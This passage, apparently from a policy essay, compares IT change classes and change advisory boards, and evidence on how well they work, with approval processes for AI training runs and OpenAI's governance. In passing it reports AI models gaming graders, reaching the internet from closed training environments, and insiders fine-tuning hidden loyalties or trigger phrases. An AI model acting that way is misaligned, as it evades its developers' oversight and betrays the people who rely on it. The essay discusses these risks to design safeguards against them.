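# Change classes and change advisory boards as a model for approving AI training runs

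## Change classes, advisory boards and AI training runs

Change management is how an IT department decides which changes to its systems may go ahead, who approves each one and when the work happens. Departments usually sort changes into classes by risk. A technician resets a password under an approval that covers all password resets. A new accounting system needs its own approval, and the riskiest work goes before a change advisory board (CAB), a group from several departments that reviews proposed changes and advises on or approves them. Companies that develop AI also have to sort work by the approval it needs. Their researchers start training runs all the time, most of them small, and the company has to decide which runs can start with an engineer's approval alone and which need the agreement of executives or the board of directors.

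Most of the IT vocabulary comes from ITIL (originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library), guidance on running IT services that a British government agency began writing in the 1980s and the certification company PeopleCert now owns. ITIL defines a change broadly. The ITIL 4 practice guide, quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, defines it as adding, altering or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. The older official glossary, ITIL (2011), includes changes to processes, metrics and documentation as well as hardware and software.

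Organisations control changes because changes break things, often in other systems. An engineer who alters a shared system can stop a service they have never heard of, and two teams can schedule work on connected systems for the same night. When something fails, the people repairing it want to know what has just changed. Partly for this reason, the University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* calls for staff to mark a change as "in progress" when they begin. Too much control also causes problems. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* lists approval bottlenecks that delay projects, along with unauthorised changes and frequent rollbacks, as signs that a department handles changes badly.

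### The classes and their approvers

The change authority is the person or group entitled to approve a given class of change. In *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, Mathenge and Hall list authorities ranging from a team or supervisor to a chief executive, board, customer or regulator, and they see no point in convening a board for low-risk work that a local manager can judge. An automated test can also serve as the change authority. According to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, it is a common misconception that the previous edition of ITIL required every change to go to the CAB.

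A standard change is routine, low-risk and documented, and the change authority has approved it in advance as a type, so individual instances need no new approval. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024), the documentation for a widely used change-tracking product, sets three conditions: staff make the change frequently, the steps are repeatable, and the change has a proven history of success. Each type still gets one full risk assessment, when it enters the catalogue.

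Any planned change without that advance approval is a normal change, and someone assesses and approves it individually before the work starts. Normal changes range from a small configuration tweak on one server to a move to a new data centre, so many organisations subdivide the class, often using the label "major". According to *ITIL Change Categories*, an article by the service-desk software vendor InvGate, a major change in ITIL 4 is a high-risk normal change and has no category of its own. The label predates ITIL 4. Stanford University (2010) divided its changes into minor, significant and major, and a contributor to the ServiceNow forum thread *Major and Minor changes dont seem to be OOTB* traced the same three terms to an earlier ITIL book, which offered them as example categories. Some organisations still use "major" as a formal class. Under the University of Missouri System's *Change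 Management Policy*, a change is major if it takes a critical service down at all, takes a lesser service down for more than four hours, or affects more than fifty users.

An emergency change follows a shortened procedure, usually to end an incident or close a security hole, and gets its full review afterwards. Urgency defines this class more than risk, which may be high or low. At North Dakota, a director can approve an emergency change by text message. The engineer then files the paperwork, and the reviewers check, among other things, that nobody is misusing the emergency route.

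The table compares the classes with two universities' rules. Brigham Young University's rules come from *Change Management*, its IT office's guide for staff.

| Class | BYU: label and approver | University of Missouri System: label and approver |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Standard": service manager and CAB, once, when the type is new | "Standard": CAB and a group of directors, once |
| Normal | "Normal – Low": service manager alone. "Normal – Medium": service manager, then CAB | "Minor": the requester's direct supervisor |
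| Major | "Normal – High": service manager, then CAB | "Major": CAB |
| Emergency | "Emergency": emergency CAB, after the work | "Emergency": one director, with CAB review at the next meeting |

Missouri's directors make the final decision on new types of standard change, but neither university names an approver above its CAB for an individual normal or major change. A narrower definition of "major" than theirs is more useful for AI training: a normal change so risky or costly that senior executives or the company's board must approve it.

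InvGate proposes classifying a change request by asking questions in a fixed order. If a documented, pre-authorised procedure exists for that exact change, it is standard. If not, and the change has to happen now to resolve or prevent a major incident or an active attack, it is an emergency. Every other change is normal, and its level of risk determines who approves it. A change that merely resembles an approved one does not qualify as standard, because nobody has assessed it.

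ITIL formally names only standard, normal and emergency changes. This appears to remain true in the current edition, ITIL (Version 5), which PeopleCert announced in January 2026. The new Foundation glossary, reprinted in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, describes "change enablement" (ITIL's present name for change management) as assessing risks, authorising changes and managing a schedule so that as many changes as possible succeed. That definition mentions no classes, but such detail belongs in the separate practice guides. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reports that PeopleCert kept the ITIL 4 guides in force at the launch and planned to update them in the second half of 2026. In *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, Jouravlev and Griffith write as two of the edition's architects and call it evolution rather than revolution. *Change Enablement*,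 on the unofficial reference site ITIL v5 Compass, lists the same three types under Version 5. Anyone drafting a policy can therefore cite ITIL for "standard", "normal" and "emergency", but should define "major" in the policy itself.

### A database upgrade from request to review

BYU illustrates its request form with an upgrade to the database behind student registration. North Dakota's procedure describes the steps around the form in more detail, so the two together cover a normal change in full.

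In BYU's example of a change request, the team that runs the registration portal wants to upgrade its database from version 14.9 to 15.2 for speed and security, and expects an outage from 10 pm to 2 am. BYU asks for a one-line summary that a non-technical reader can follow, a fuller description with the reasons, a verification plan and a contingency plan. To verify the upgrade, the team will run load tests, check the portal's response times and have the service desk confirm that students can log in. If error rates exceed 5% in ten minutes, the contingency plan is to restore the version 14.9 backup and notify the people affected. BYU requires both plans to be specific and measurable, and reports that vague or incomplete fields are the most common cause of rejections.

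Risk assessment comes next. At North Dakota, a qualified colleague from the requester's own team first checks that the steps are correct and that the test and backout plans would work. The request form then covers whether the team has tested the change, how hard it would be to reverse, whether other departments are involved and how busy the systems will be at the time. A small matrix combines the risk of the change with its impact, which depends largely on the number of users: up to ten is low, 11 to 50 is medium and more than 50 is high. The change to the registration database affects thousands of users, so it goes to the CAB. High-impact changes go there even where the matrix rates the risk as low.

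At BYU, the change manager reviews the documents, the service manager approves them, and the engineer presents the upgrade at the board's weekly meeting in the week before the work. BYU tells its staff that responsibility for the decision passes to the board once it approves a change. Whether such boards reduce failures is disputed.

Scheduling means putting the work on a shared calendar, where other teams can spot a clash, and warning people. BYU asks for a campus-wide announcement two to three weeks ahead, a technical notice two business days ahead and a briefing for the service desk at least 48 hours ahead. If the board meets in the week before the work and the campus needs two weeks' notice, the team has to go to the board early or announce a date that the board could still change.

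On the night of the upgrade, the engineer carries out only the approved steps. In North Dakota, staff who depart from the plan or start at the wrong time can lose the right to make any changes. If the upgrade is unfinished when the approved window closes, it counts as failed, and the engineer must reverse it or get emergency approval to continue.

As the last step, North Dakota's CAB reviews every normal and emergency change, including cancelled ones, and closes the record. If the error rate had passed 5% and the team had gone back to version 14.9, the team's manager would also have had to write up the root cause, the effect on the university and how the team would prevent a repeat.

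If the team did this sort of work every month, part of it could become a standard change. Under the University of St. Thomas' *IT Change Management Policy* (2022), the owner of the service can authorise server patching in advance, while an upgrade to a major new version goes to the CAB, which is probably where most engineers would draw the line. Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* even treats the creation of a new database instance as standard. So the registration team might write a procedure for monthly patches within version 15. It would apply each patch to a spare copy of the database first, so that students notice nothing, and use the same script and the same 5% trigger each time. At North Dakota the team would submit the procedure as a normal change and ask the CAB to approve the type. The team would then log each month's patch and the tracking system would approve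 it automatically, but the upgrade to version 16 would still go to the board.

Doing a change often is not enough to make it standard. North Dakota requires that a standard change have no effect on customers, so a four-hour outage would disqualify the upgrade however often the team had done it. Mathenge and Hall note that even an approved standard change needs a new assessment when someone modifies the procedure or an incident occurs. Atlassian expects the share of changes that are pre-approved to grow as an organisation learns from its incidents, which seems right if somebody keeps checking the catalogue.

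### What happens in AI training

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. Pre-training comes first and usually takes months. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text (or image, or sound) across a huge body of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make it answer in a certain style or handle legal documents.

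In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a grader (a person, a piece of software or another model) scores the attempts. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The model often runs code and uses tools to do its tasks, so it is already acting on computer systems during training, though only on ones the developer has set aside for the purpose.

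During any of these stages the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Staff can use a checkpoint as a working model or start another run from it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, whether or not it is later released publicly. Release makes the model available to people outside the company.

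The IT definition of a change fits the release of a model much better than its training. BYU limits the term to additions, modifications and removals in a production environment, the live systems that people depend on. The 2011 ITIL glossary notes that organisations typically control development environments less tightly than test or live ones. By that convention, a training run is development work, so nobody outside the team has to approve anything until the finished model is about to go live.

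This is sensible for most software, because code that nobody has installed does nothing. But an engineer can start using a checkpoint the same afternoon, a thief can copy it, and a model in RL training may find a way to affect systems outside the ones set aside for it. A scheme for AI therefore has to widen the definition of a change so that starting a training run and releasing a model each count as one.

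A change process for AI training runs also needs new measures of risk. North Dakota's matrix gives a high-risk change that affects no more than ten users the same overall rating as a password reset, which is approved automatically. The largest training run in the world interrupts no users on the day it begins, so if the matrix were taken literally, the run would be approved automatically too. The university built the matrix to prevent outages. An AI developer that adopted an off-the-shelf change process without altering the scoring would get roughly the same result, so it needs to replace the count of interrupted users with measures such as compute, capability and audience.

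### Two reasons to approve a training run

One reason is to prevent accidents. A model can come out of training with abilities the developer did not plan for, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or with unwanted habits, such as satisfying the grader without doing the task. If someone has to approve the run before it starts, they can ask what tests the team will run and on which checkpoints, who will have access to the weights, what the model can reach on the network during RL, and which result would stop the run. These questions correspond to the verification and contingency plans for the database upgrade, but the contingency plan is weaker here. Going back to version 14.9 restores the registration portal almost completely, while deleting a checkpoint achieves little if someone has already copied it or if the model has already acted on an outside system. This is a reason to do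 more of the scrutiny before the start than IT departments do.

The other reason to require approval is to prevent one person or a small group from secretly building or altering a powerful model. If a model does much of the work of a company or government, whoever shapes its behaviour has considerable power over that institution. An insider with access to the weights could fine-tune the model to favour the insider's interests or to obey hidden instructions after a certain phrase, and colleagues who use it afterwards might have no practical way to tell. The insider could also make a private copy that refuses nothing. Requiring approval means that at least one other person sees the proposal and that a record of it exists, so any run without a record is suspicious.

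The size of a training run is a fair first guide to how much attention it deserves when the concern is accidents, but a poor one when the concern is concealment. A designer who has only accidents in mind will probably miss this difference. A giant pre-training run is hard to hide because it involves hundreds of people and a visible share of the company's chips, but a short fine-tuning run on the company's best model is cheap and quick and could be enough to plant a hidden loyalty.

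The right approver also depends on whether the review is meant to catch accidents or concealment. A reviewer looking for accidents needs expertise, and can assume that the proposer would want to hear about a mistake. The people with the most expertise are usually on the proposer's own team, which is where North Dakota finds its peer reviewers. If the reviewer is looking for concealment, they cannot assume good faith, and a teammate may be involved in it. AI developers already require some approvals, and the right approver for each depends on which of these purposes it serves.

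Separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a change cannot be the only person to approve it, is the established safeguard against a dishonest insider. Accountants rely on it because a programmer who could both change the payroll software and approve the change could steal money and hide the theft. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists it, as "segregation of duties", among the key concepts of financial control. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, gives it a separate framework in the manual for auditing federal information systems, next to the framework for controlling changes.

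IT departments apply the rule flexibly. *ITS Unit*, the change standard of the University of North Carolina's IT division, makes the CAB responsible for ensuring that different people approve and implement changes, to the extent "necessary and possible". At Missouri, board members monitor the recorded approvals for staff who have approved their own work without authority. A small IT office may need that flexibility because it may have only one person who understands a given system. An AI developer has less reason to allow exceptions for its most capable models. Even strict separation can't stop two colleagues from colluding, with one proposing a run and the other approving it, so for the most consequential runs at least one approver should come from outside the proposer's team and chain of command.

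## How change advisory boards work and how well they do it

### Members, papers and decisions

The University of North Carolina's IT division has published a fairly full description of its board. Senior IT leaders choose the members, who include service managers, user support managers, technical experts, outside parties and, if necessary, customers. UNC also wants to hear from specialists in networks, application development, servers, the service desk, the operations centre and security, and the security specialist represents privacy too. The group is this broad because the person who would spot a problem may work in a different department.

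A change manager organises and runs the meetings. UNC's change manager also assesses each proposal on technical and business grounds and consults the people it would affect. The meeting papers are mainly request forms, like the one for BYU's database upgrade. UNC publishes no agenda, but the board's duties imply that meetings cover new requests, emergency changes since the last meeting, an audit of standard changes, and what to announce to the campus.

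Much of the division's work never reaches the board. UNC exempts day-to-day changes from formal approval if they need no outage and do not harm customers. The team that develops the university's business applications makes so many changes that it has its own process of analysis, design and quality review. Only its normal and emergency changes above a certain impact then go to the board, as the last step.

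Some change boards advise and others decide. UNC's does both, and UNC calls it a "Change Approval Advisory Board" in one place and a "Change Approval Board" in another. The board can approve a request by consensus, through a template it agreed in advance or through a person with delegated authority, and the chief information officer can grant written exceptions to the rules. A purely advisory board leaves the decision with a named manager, who then answers for it. When a board decides by consensus, its members share responsibility, and each can assume that somebody else has read the rollback plan. A policy for AI training runs should therefore name the person or group that makes the final decision, in addition to listing the board's members.

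Yates's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* describes a much less useful meeting than you would expect from UNC's rules. Cautious people from around the organisation work through a long list of changes that has built up over the week. Most of the changes concern only one or two of them, and the board asks each time whether the change will cause downtime and whether there is a rollback plan. Yates is a consultant who helps companies release database changes faster, and he was writing on the blog of a company that sells deployment software, so his account is hardly neutral. Some of his description matches what a British regulator later found in banks and other financial firms.

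### How long a request waits

UNC's standard sets no meeting frequency or deadline for papers, but BYU's board meets weekly. If a weekly board wanted papers three days before each meeting, a request that was ready just before the deadline would wait three days. A request that just missed the deadline would wait ten days, seven for the next deadline and three more for the meeting. If requests became ready at random times, the average wait would be 6.5 days, with 3.5 days before the deadline and three after it.

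Boards also defer requests, usually to get more information. Suppose the board defers one in ten at every meeting, including requests that it has deferred before. Then a tenth of requests wait an extra week, a hundredth wait a second extra week, and so on. The sum is one ninth of a week, so deferral adds about 0.8 days to the average. In general, with T days between meetings, papers due L days ahead and a share p deferred each time:

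average wait = T/2 + L + T × p/(1 − p)

Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a summary of the research firm's findings, describes the classic board as meeting every two weeks. The table gives the wait in days for that schedule and for two schedules with weekly meetings.

| Timetable | Shortest | Average | Longest without deferral | Average with one in ten deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, papers three days before | 3 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 |
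| Weekly, papers one day before | 1 | 4.5 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Every two weeks, papers three days before | 3 | 10 | 17 | 11.6 |

The formula holds only if a team can answer the board's questions in time for the next deadline. If the board meets weekly and papers are due three days before each meeting, the team has four days to answer. If it needs five, the deferral lasts two weeks.

Teams that know the board's timetable can wait less than the average by finishing just before a deadline, and a team that plans its database upgrade months ahead loses almost no time. The delay falls mostly on work whose timing nobody can predict, such as a small repair or the next step in a series of experiments. Yates points out that with a weekly board, an hour's work can wait 168 hours. If papers are due three days before the meeting, the wait can reach 240 hours.

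Change approval also involves paperwork. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes Gus Paul, a director at Morgan Stanley, on an engineer there who recorded everything it took to get a single line of code into production. The engineer needed three tickets in the project tracker, a change ticket and 81 steps to create the paperwork and get it approved.

### What the DORA surveys found

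The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it work as one team and release small changes often. DORA's researchers survey people in the industry and score their organisations on two measures of speed and two of stability. The speed measures are how often a team releases changes and the lead time from finished code to running service. The stability measures are how long the team takes to restore service after a fault and the change failure rate, which is the share of changes that cause a fault and need repair.

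Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which several of the same researchers wrote from more than 9,200 survey responses, contained an early form of the finding. Delivery was much slower where an outside body had to approve releases, but restore times were no different and the effect on failed changes was negligible. Teams that reviewed each other's work performed better. Co-author Jez Humble wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (2014) that outside approval did "almost nothing to improve stability".

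The 2014 result on failures is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could not link the change failure rate to any specific practice. They eventually dropped that rate from their index of IT performance. In the same data, automated testing was associated with shorter lead times but had no strong link to the failure rate. Few people conclude from this that testing fails to catch bugs, and it would be equally hasty to conclude from the missing link for boards that they don't prevent failures.

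Forsgren, Humble and Kim made the case against boards famous in their book *Accelerate* (2018). Yates dates its data to the surveys of 2014 to 2017, and the newsletter Refactoring puts the research behind the book at more than 20,000 engineers and managers in over 2,000 organisations. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, its authors compared four ways to handle approval:

| Who approves changes to live systems | Link with delivery performance |
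|---|---|
| An outside manager or board approves every change | Worse |
| Approval for high-risk changes only | None |
| Colleagues review each other's changes | Better |
| Nobody | Better |

*Accelerate* reports that outside approval was correlated with longer lead times, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the change failure rate. It calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", and argues that a board unfamiliar with the system has little chance of working out the effects of a release that may contain tens of thousands of lines of code written by hundreds of engineers.

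DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) tested the point again with almost 1,000 new respondents. People whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to work in the lowest-performing group. The researchers found no link between formal approval and lower failure rates. They did find support for the idea that approvals could cause failures by slowing the process down. In this account, teams respond to the delay by saving up their changes and releasing them in larger batches, which are more likely to break something and harder to repair. Respondents who clearly understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

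These findings are correlations from a survey at a single point in time. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that already practise some DevOps. Respondents also judged their own organisations. Team Topologies reports that Toby Weston, who helped run the survey inside Deutsche Bank, worried that experienced teams would rate themselves harshly and less mature teams would overrate themselves.

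The 2.6 figure partly follows from how DORA defines its lowest group, whose members take between one and six months to get finished code into service. Time spent waiting for a board counts towards that lead time, so boards would push organisations towards the lowest group even if they prevented a fair number of faults. The figure is good evidence that boards are slow, as we would expect when changes have to wait for a meeting.

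DORA's 2019 survey also recorded failure rates in only six bands, the best of which ran from 0 to 15%. If a board had cut its organisation's failures from 12% of changes to 3%, the answer would have stayed in the same band. So the survey can rule out large improvements in organisations with very high failure rates, but it provides little evidence about organisations whose failure rates were already fairly low.

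### A million changes at British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, regulates Britain's financial firms and could ask them for their actual records. Its review, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), covered more than a million changes to live systems that a sample of firms made in 2019. The FCA added questionnaires and workshops. The law firm summary Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the main rates:

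| Type of change | Share that caused an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major changes | 3.8% | 2,600 |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% | – |

About 14% of the 13,767 incidents affected customers. Incidents caused by changes tended to be more serious than others. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of those that firms rated high severity.

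The rate for major changes gives mild support to sorting changes by risk. From the FCA's figures, the firms made roughly 68,000 major changes, and the rest of their changes had an incident rate of about 1.4%. The changes that firms labelled major were therefore between two and three times as risky as the rest. But about four-fifths of all incidents came from changes that were not major, so even a perfect board could not have prevented them if it saw only major changes.

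Emergency changes skip most of the usual scrutiny, yet they failed no more often than other changes. According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA guesses that staff may take more care in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when they make the change. In the second case, firms would presumably log a failed repair under the existing incident. The 1.5% failure rate for emergency changes would then be too low, and the comparison would be weak evidence against scrutiny.

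Critics of change advisory boards most often cite their approval rate. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide real assurance, and suggested that they may work more like flight control, keeping changes from interfering with each other without inspecting the changes themselves. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) called this rubber-stamping, and added that firms had expressed confidence in their ability to assess risky changes but were probably overestimating it.

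But an approval rate of 92% or 93% doesn't show how good a board's judgement is, because even an excellent board would approve most changes. Only 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, so a board with perfect foresight would have needed to stop only about one more major change in 26.

A board can also affect requests before it votes on them. Engineers who expect hard questions may fix a weak rollback plan or drop a proposal they cannot defend. At BYU, the change manager and the service manager both review a request before the board does, so the worst requests should never reach the meeting. To check for these effects, a firm would need to keep the first draft of each request and record how many requests its staff rewrote, postponed or withdrew. A board that went a year without rejecting a request or prompting any changes would be hard to justify.

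The number of changes makes it doubtful that boards can scrutinize each one properly, at least in the larger firms. King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, reports that firms in the sample averaged 35,000 changes each in 2019. Together with the incident figures, this implies about 25 firms and some 2,800 major changes per firm, or more than 50 a week. If one board considered all the major changes in a two-hour weekly meeting, each would get just over two minutes. If it had to consider every change, each would get about eleven seconds. Large firms may well run several boards, which would allow more time for each change.

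In favour of formal oversight, the FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of changes that led to incidents. But "governance" here covers much more than a board, and the finding may reflect other strengths. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services*, stress that the success factors overlap, because firms with frequent releases also used more cloud computing and depended less on old technology. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the successful firms also spent more of their IT budget on change and released smaller updates more often. A firm with modern systems and stable management would probably have few incidents with or without a board.

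The review is good evidence of how often changes fail and how rarely boards refuse them. It doesn't show whether the boards prevented any failures, because none of the published figures compare firms that had a board with firms that did not.

### Every change, or only the risky ones

Forrester's surveys help to separate the effect of the board from that of the rest of the change process. A significant share of the organisations in its research still sent every change to a board, whatever the risk. Forrester found no correlation between this practice and better availability, better business results or a lower change failure rate. But effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with availability in the study, and organisations that had streamlined their process were much more likely to report superior business performance. The link with availability may be partly circular,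 since people whose systems stay up are likely to call their change process effective. Still, Forrester seems right to warn that *Accelerate* does not show that organisations can do without a change process, because the book's research compares central approval with approval close to the team.

Hardly anyone would propose that an AI developer's board approve every fine-tuning run, so the result for boards that review only high-risk changes matters more here. *Accelerate* found no correlation between this kind of review and delivery performance, in a sentence quoted in full in another reader's notes, *Book thoughts and notes Accelerate*. This is fairly encouraging for a selective board, because requiring approval for every change was associated with slower delivery, but it is not evidence of a benefit.

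DORA's 2019 result appears to conflict with this. It linked low performance to a formal process in which a board or senior manager approves "significant changes", which sounds very much like a board for high-risk changes only. The two surveys may have used different questions, or respondents may have understood "significant" differently. In an organisation where most releases are large, a rule about significant changes covers nearly everything. A designer can't rely much on the book's result unless the board also handles only a small share of changes.

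Boards and poor performance could also go together because failures lead companies to create boards. Yates notes that organisations often set up a board after a run of failed releases, and DORA describes the same reaction. Suppose a company with a failure rate of 20% creates a board and brings the rate down to 10%. A later survey would compare it with companies that never needed a board and have a rate of 5%, so the board would look harmful even though it had halved the failures. Large companies also have more boards, and they deliver more slowly for other reasons, such as old systems that depend on each other. DORA checked for the effect of company size, but a survey taken at one time cannot show what each company was like before it had a board.

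Organisations can also combine formal approval with automation. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey by two companies that sell automation tools, sorted organisations into four groups by how much they relied on each. The group it calls "operationally mature" scored high on both. These organisations used committees, several levels of management approval and fixed time windows for changes, and they also tested and deployed their changes automatically. A second group relied mainly on automation, a third on manual approval and a fourth on neither. A survey that records only whether an organisation has a board cannot distinguish the operationally mature group from organisations that have a committee but few automated checks.

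Puppet and CircleCI also asked whether people approved changes without proper consideration or bypassed the process without consequences, and treated both as evasion. A study of whether boards work should probably separate boards that examine changes from boards that approve them without scrutiny, since the latter delay changes as much as a real review does but provide few of its benefits.

A large company could test whether boards reduce failures by introducing one in randomly chosen departments and comparing their failures with those of the other departments over the following year. DORA's researchers explain that they use surveys because companies will not sacrifice profits to serve as a control group. On the existing evidence, boards clearly cause delay and probably do little good for routine changes. Nobody has good evidence either way on whether a well-run board prevents failures among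 the few riskiest changes.

### Peer review, automated tests and a different job for the board

DORA recommends moving approval into the team's ordinary work. A colleague reviews each change when the author submits it, while it is still small. Automated tests then run on it, and monitoring catches faults soon after release. The review tool records who wrote the change and who approved it, which gives auditors a better trail than meeting minutes. DORA also advises teams to look for high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny. The same process should be fast enough for staff to use in an emergency, which would remove much of the need for a separate emergency route.

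Software can also enforce limits that no colleague can waive. DORA gives the example of a check that blocks a change, even after peer review, if it would raise computing or storage costs above a set threshold. An AI developer could build a similar check into the system that starts training jobs, so that a job above a certain size cannot start until the right person approves it.

DORA still wants the board to help teams coordinate and keep each other informed, to improve the process itself, and to weigh in on decisions that senior people have to make, such as whether to accept more risk to reach the market sooner. The decision to release a new AI model looks a lot like one of those senior decisions. Even the best-known critics of change boards would therefore leave it to a senior group, though they would not want that group to check the code.

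Yates proposes a compromise for organisations that already have a board. A change could skip the meeting if a teammate has reviewed it, it has passed its tests, it goes out through the automated system, and the team has stayed within its allowance of faults for the past 30 days. Teams would have a reason to put effort into testing, and the board would have more time for risky changes. The proposal is similar to a standard change, except that it considers the team's recent record as well as the type of work.

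It is less clear how well peer review protects against a dishonest insider. DORA and *Accelerate* hold that a teammate's approval satisfies separation of duties, and Yates argues that it is a better defence against fraud than a board, because the teammate reads the code. Yates has a point, since a committee with two minutes per item will not find a hidden instruction in a fine-tuning dataset. But a teammate may be colluding with the author, so the riskiest runs still need an approver from outside the team who has time to read the details. The DORA, FCA and Forrester figures cover speed, faults and availability, and provide almost no evidence on whether any form of approval deters sabotage.

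### Rare and irreversible harm

The case against boards comes from work in which failures are common and usually repairable. Yates goes furthest, arguing that a team could live with a 25% failure rate if it restores service quickly enough. This is reasonable for a registration portal that goes down for four minutes. But if a developer releases a model's weights publicly and then finds that the model helps people make biological weapons, it can't undo the release, because strangers already have copies.

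The value of a review depends on how likely the harm is, how much of it the review prevents and how bad it would be. If a software change has a 2% chance of causing an outage, a board prevents one outage in ten and the delay costs $1,000, the average outage has to cost at least $500,000 for the review to be worthwhile. Few routine changes meet that test. If a model release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, a board that prevents one such disaster in ten is worth $100 million per release, even though it will almost always seem to have achieved nothing. These numbers are invented, and those for the model release especially could be off by a factor of a hundred either way. But they show that boards could be worth the delay for the most dangerous models even if they aren't for everyday software.

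A developer also cannot wait for its own failure statistics, because it makes too few major releases. The FCA had data on about 68,000 major changes from one year. A developer that has made 30 major releases without a disaster can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk per release is below about 10%. Showing reliably that a board had halved a 1% risk would take nearly 5,000 releases with a board and as many without. The developer will have to judge its board by other signs, such as how often the board changed a plan, or how often later tests found a problem that the board should have asked about.

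Some of the criticism still applies to training runs, because it is about how people behave in meetings and has little to do with software. Reviewers who don't understand a proposal will approve it or ask a standard question about the rollback plan. A board with too many items will skim them. An AI developer can avoid overloading its board more easily than a bank can, since a board that sees three major runs a month can spend an afternoon on each.

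Expertise is a harder problem for boards, because in ordinary software a teammate who knows the system can often predict what a change will do and an outsider can't. This is much of the argument for peer review. With a large training run, nobody can predict with confidence what the finished model will be able to do, including the people who designed the run, so a teammate has less of an advantage on the question that matters most. A teammate is still much better placed to catch technical mistakes, such as a faulty grader in reinforcement learning. But a board can judge a team's plans for testing the model, securing the weights and stopping the run without reading the training code.

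The batching problem may be worse in AI than in ordinary software. Participants in the FCA's workshops said that major changes failed because they were complex and hard to split into smaller pieces. Long pre-training runs are hard to split too. If each approval takes a week, a research team also has a reason to request one big run instead of four small ones, even though it could learn something from each small run. Requiring approval could therefore make the riskiest runs larger. A board could limit this by approving a long run in stages, with a decision at agreed checkpoints, so that the team can start early and the board sees some results before approving the rest.

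## Approvals that AI developers already require

The leading AI developers wrote their first safety policies mainly to control the release of models. In September 2026 OpenAI began adding an approval before some training runs, after two incidents in which its models reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. None of the companies' policies sorts work into standard, normal and major changes. One OpenAI policy has a section on "change management", but it is about edits to the policy itself.

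California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar emphasis. It requires large developers to publish how they review risks when deciding to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company, but not when deciding to start a training run.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, divides release decisions among an advisory group, the chief executive and the board. Company leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

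In IT terms, the SAG is a purely advisory CAB and the chief executive is the change authority, so one identifiable person is accountable for each release. But that person also leads the company that profits from the release and has a say in who sits on the advisory group. How well this arrangement works depends largely on whether the board would intervene.

The committee was not very independent at first. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, its original members in 2024 included chief executive Sam Altman and several senior employees, so some of them would have been overseeing their own work. Later that year, OpenAI reorganised the committee under an outside chair and without Altman. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

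The Preparedness Framework also has a fast track, which lets staff ask the SAG to deal urgently with a severe risk that develops quickly. This is nearly the opposite of an emergency change in IT, which postpones the review instead of bringing it forward.

A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), deals with legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI published it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Under the new policy, staff estimate the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If that risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development, internal use and release, and it must record why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. If the risk is too high, the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

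The policy allows development to continue if the risk is acceptable, but an unacceptable risk only rules out deployment. Nobody therefore has a clear duty to stop training a model that has failed the test. The policy also doesn't specify who gives approval, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment.

These arrangements were changing in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a reorganisation, which OpenAI called streamlining, ahead of the company's planned stock market listing. An advisory group relies on other people to run tests and write reports, so breaking up a team that did this work could weaken OpenAI's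 Safety Advisory Group (SAG) even if its formal powers stayed the same.

### A safety case before reinforcement learning

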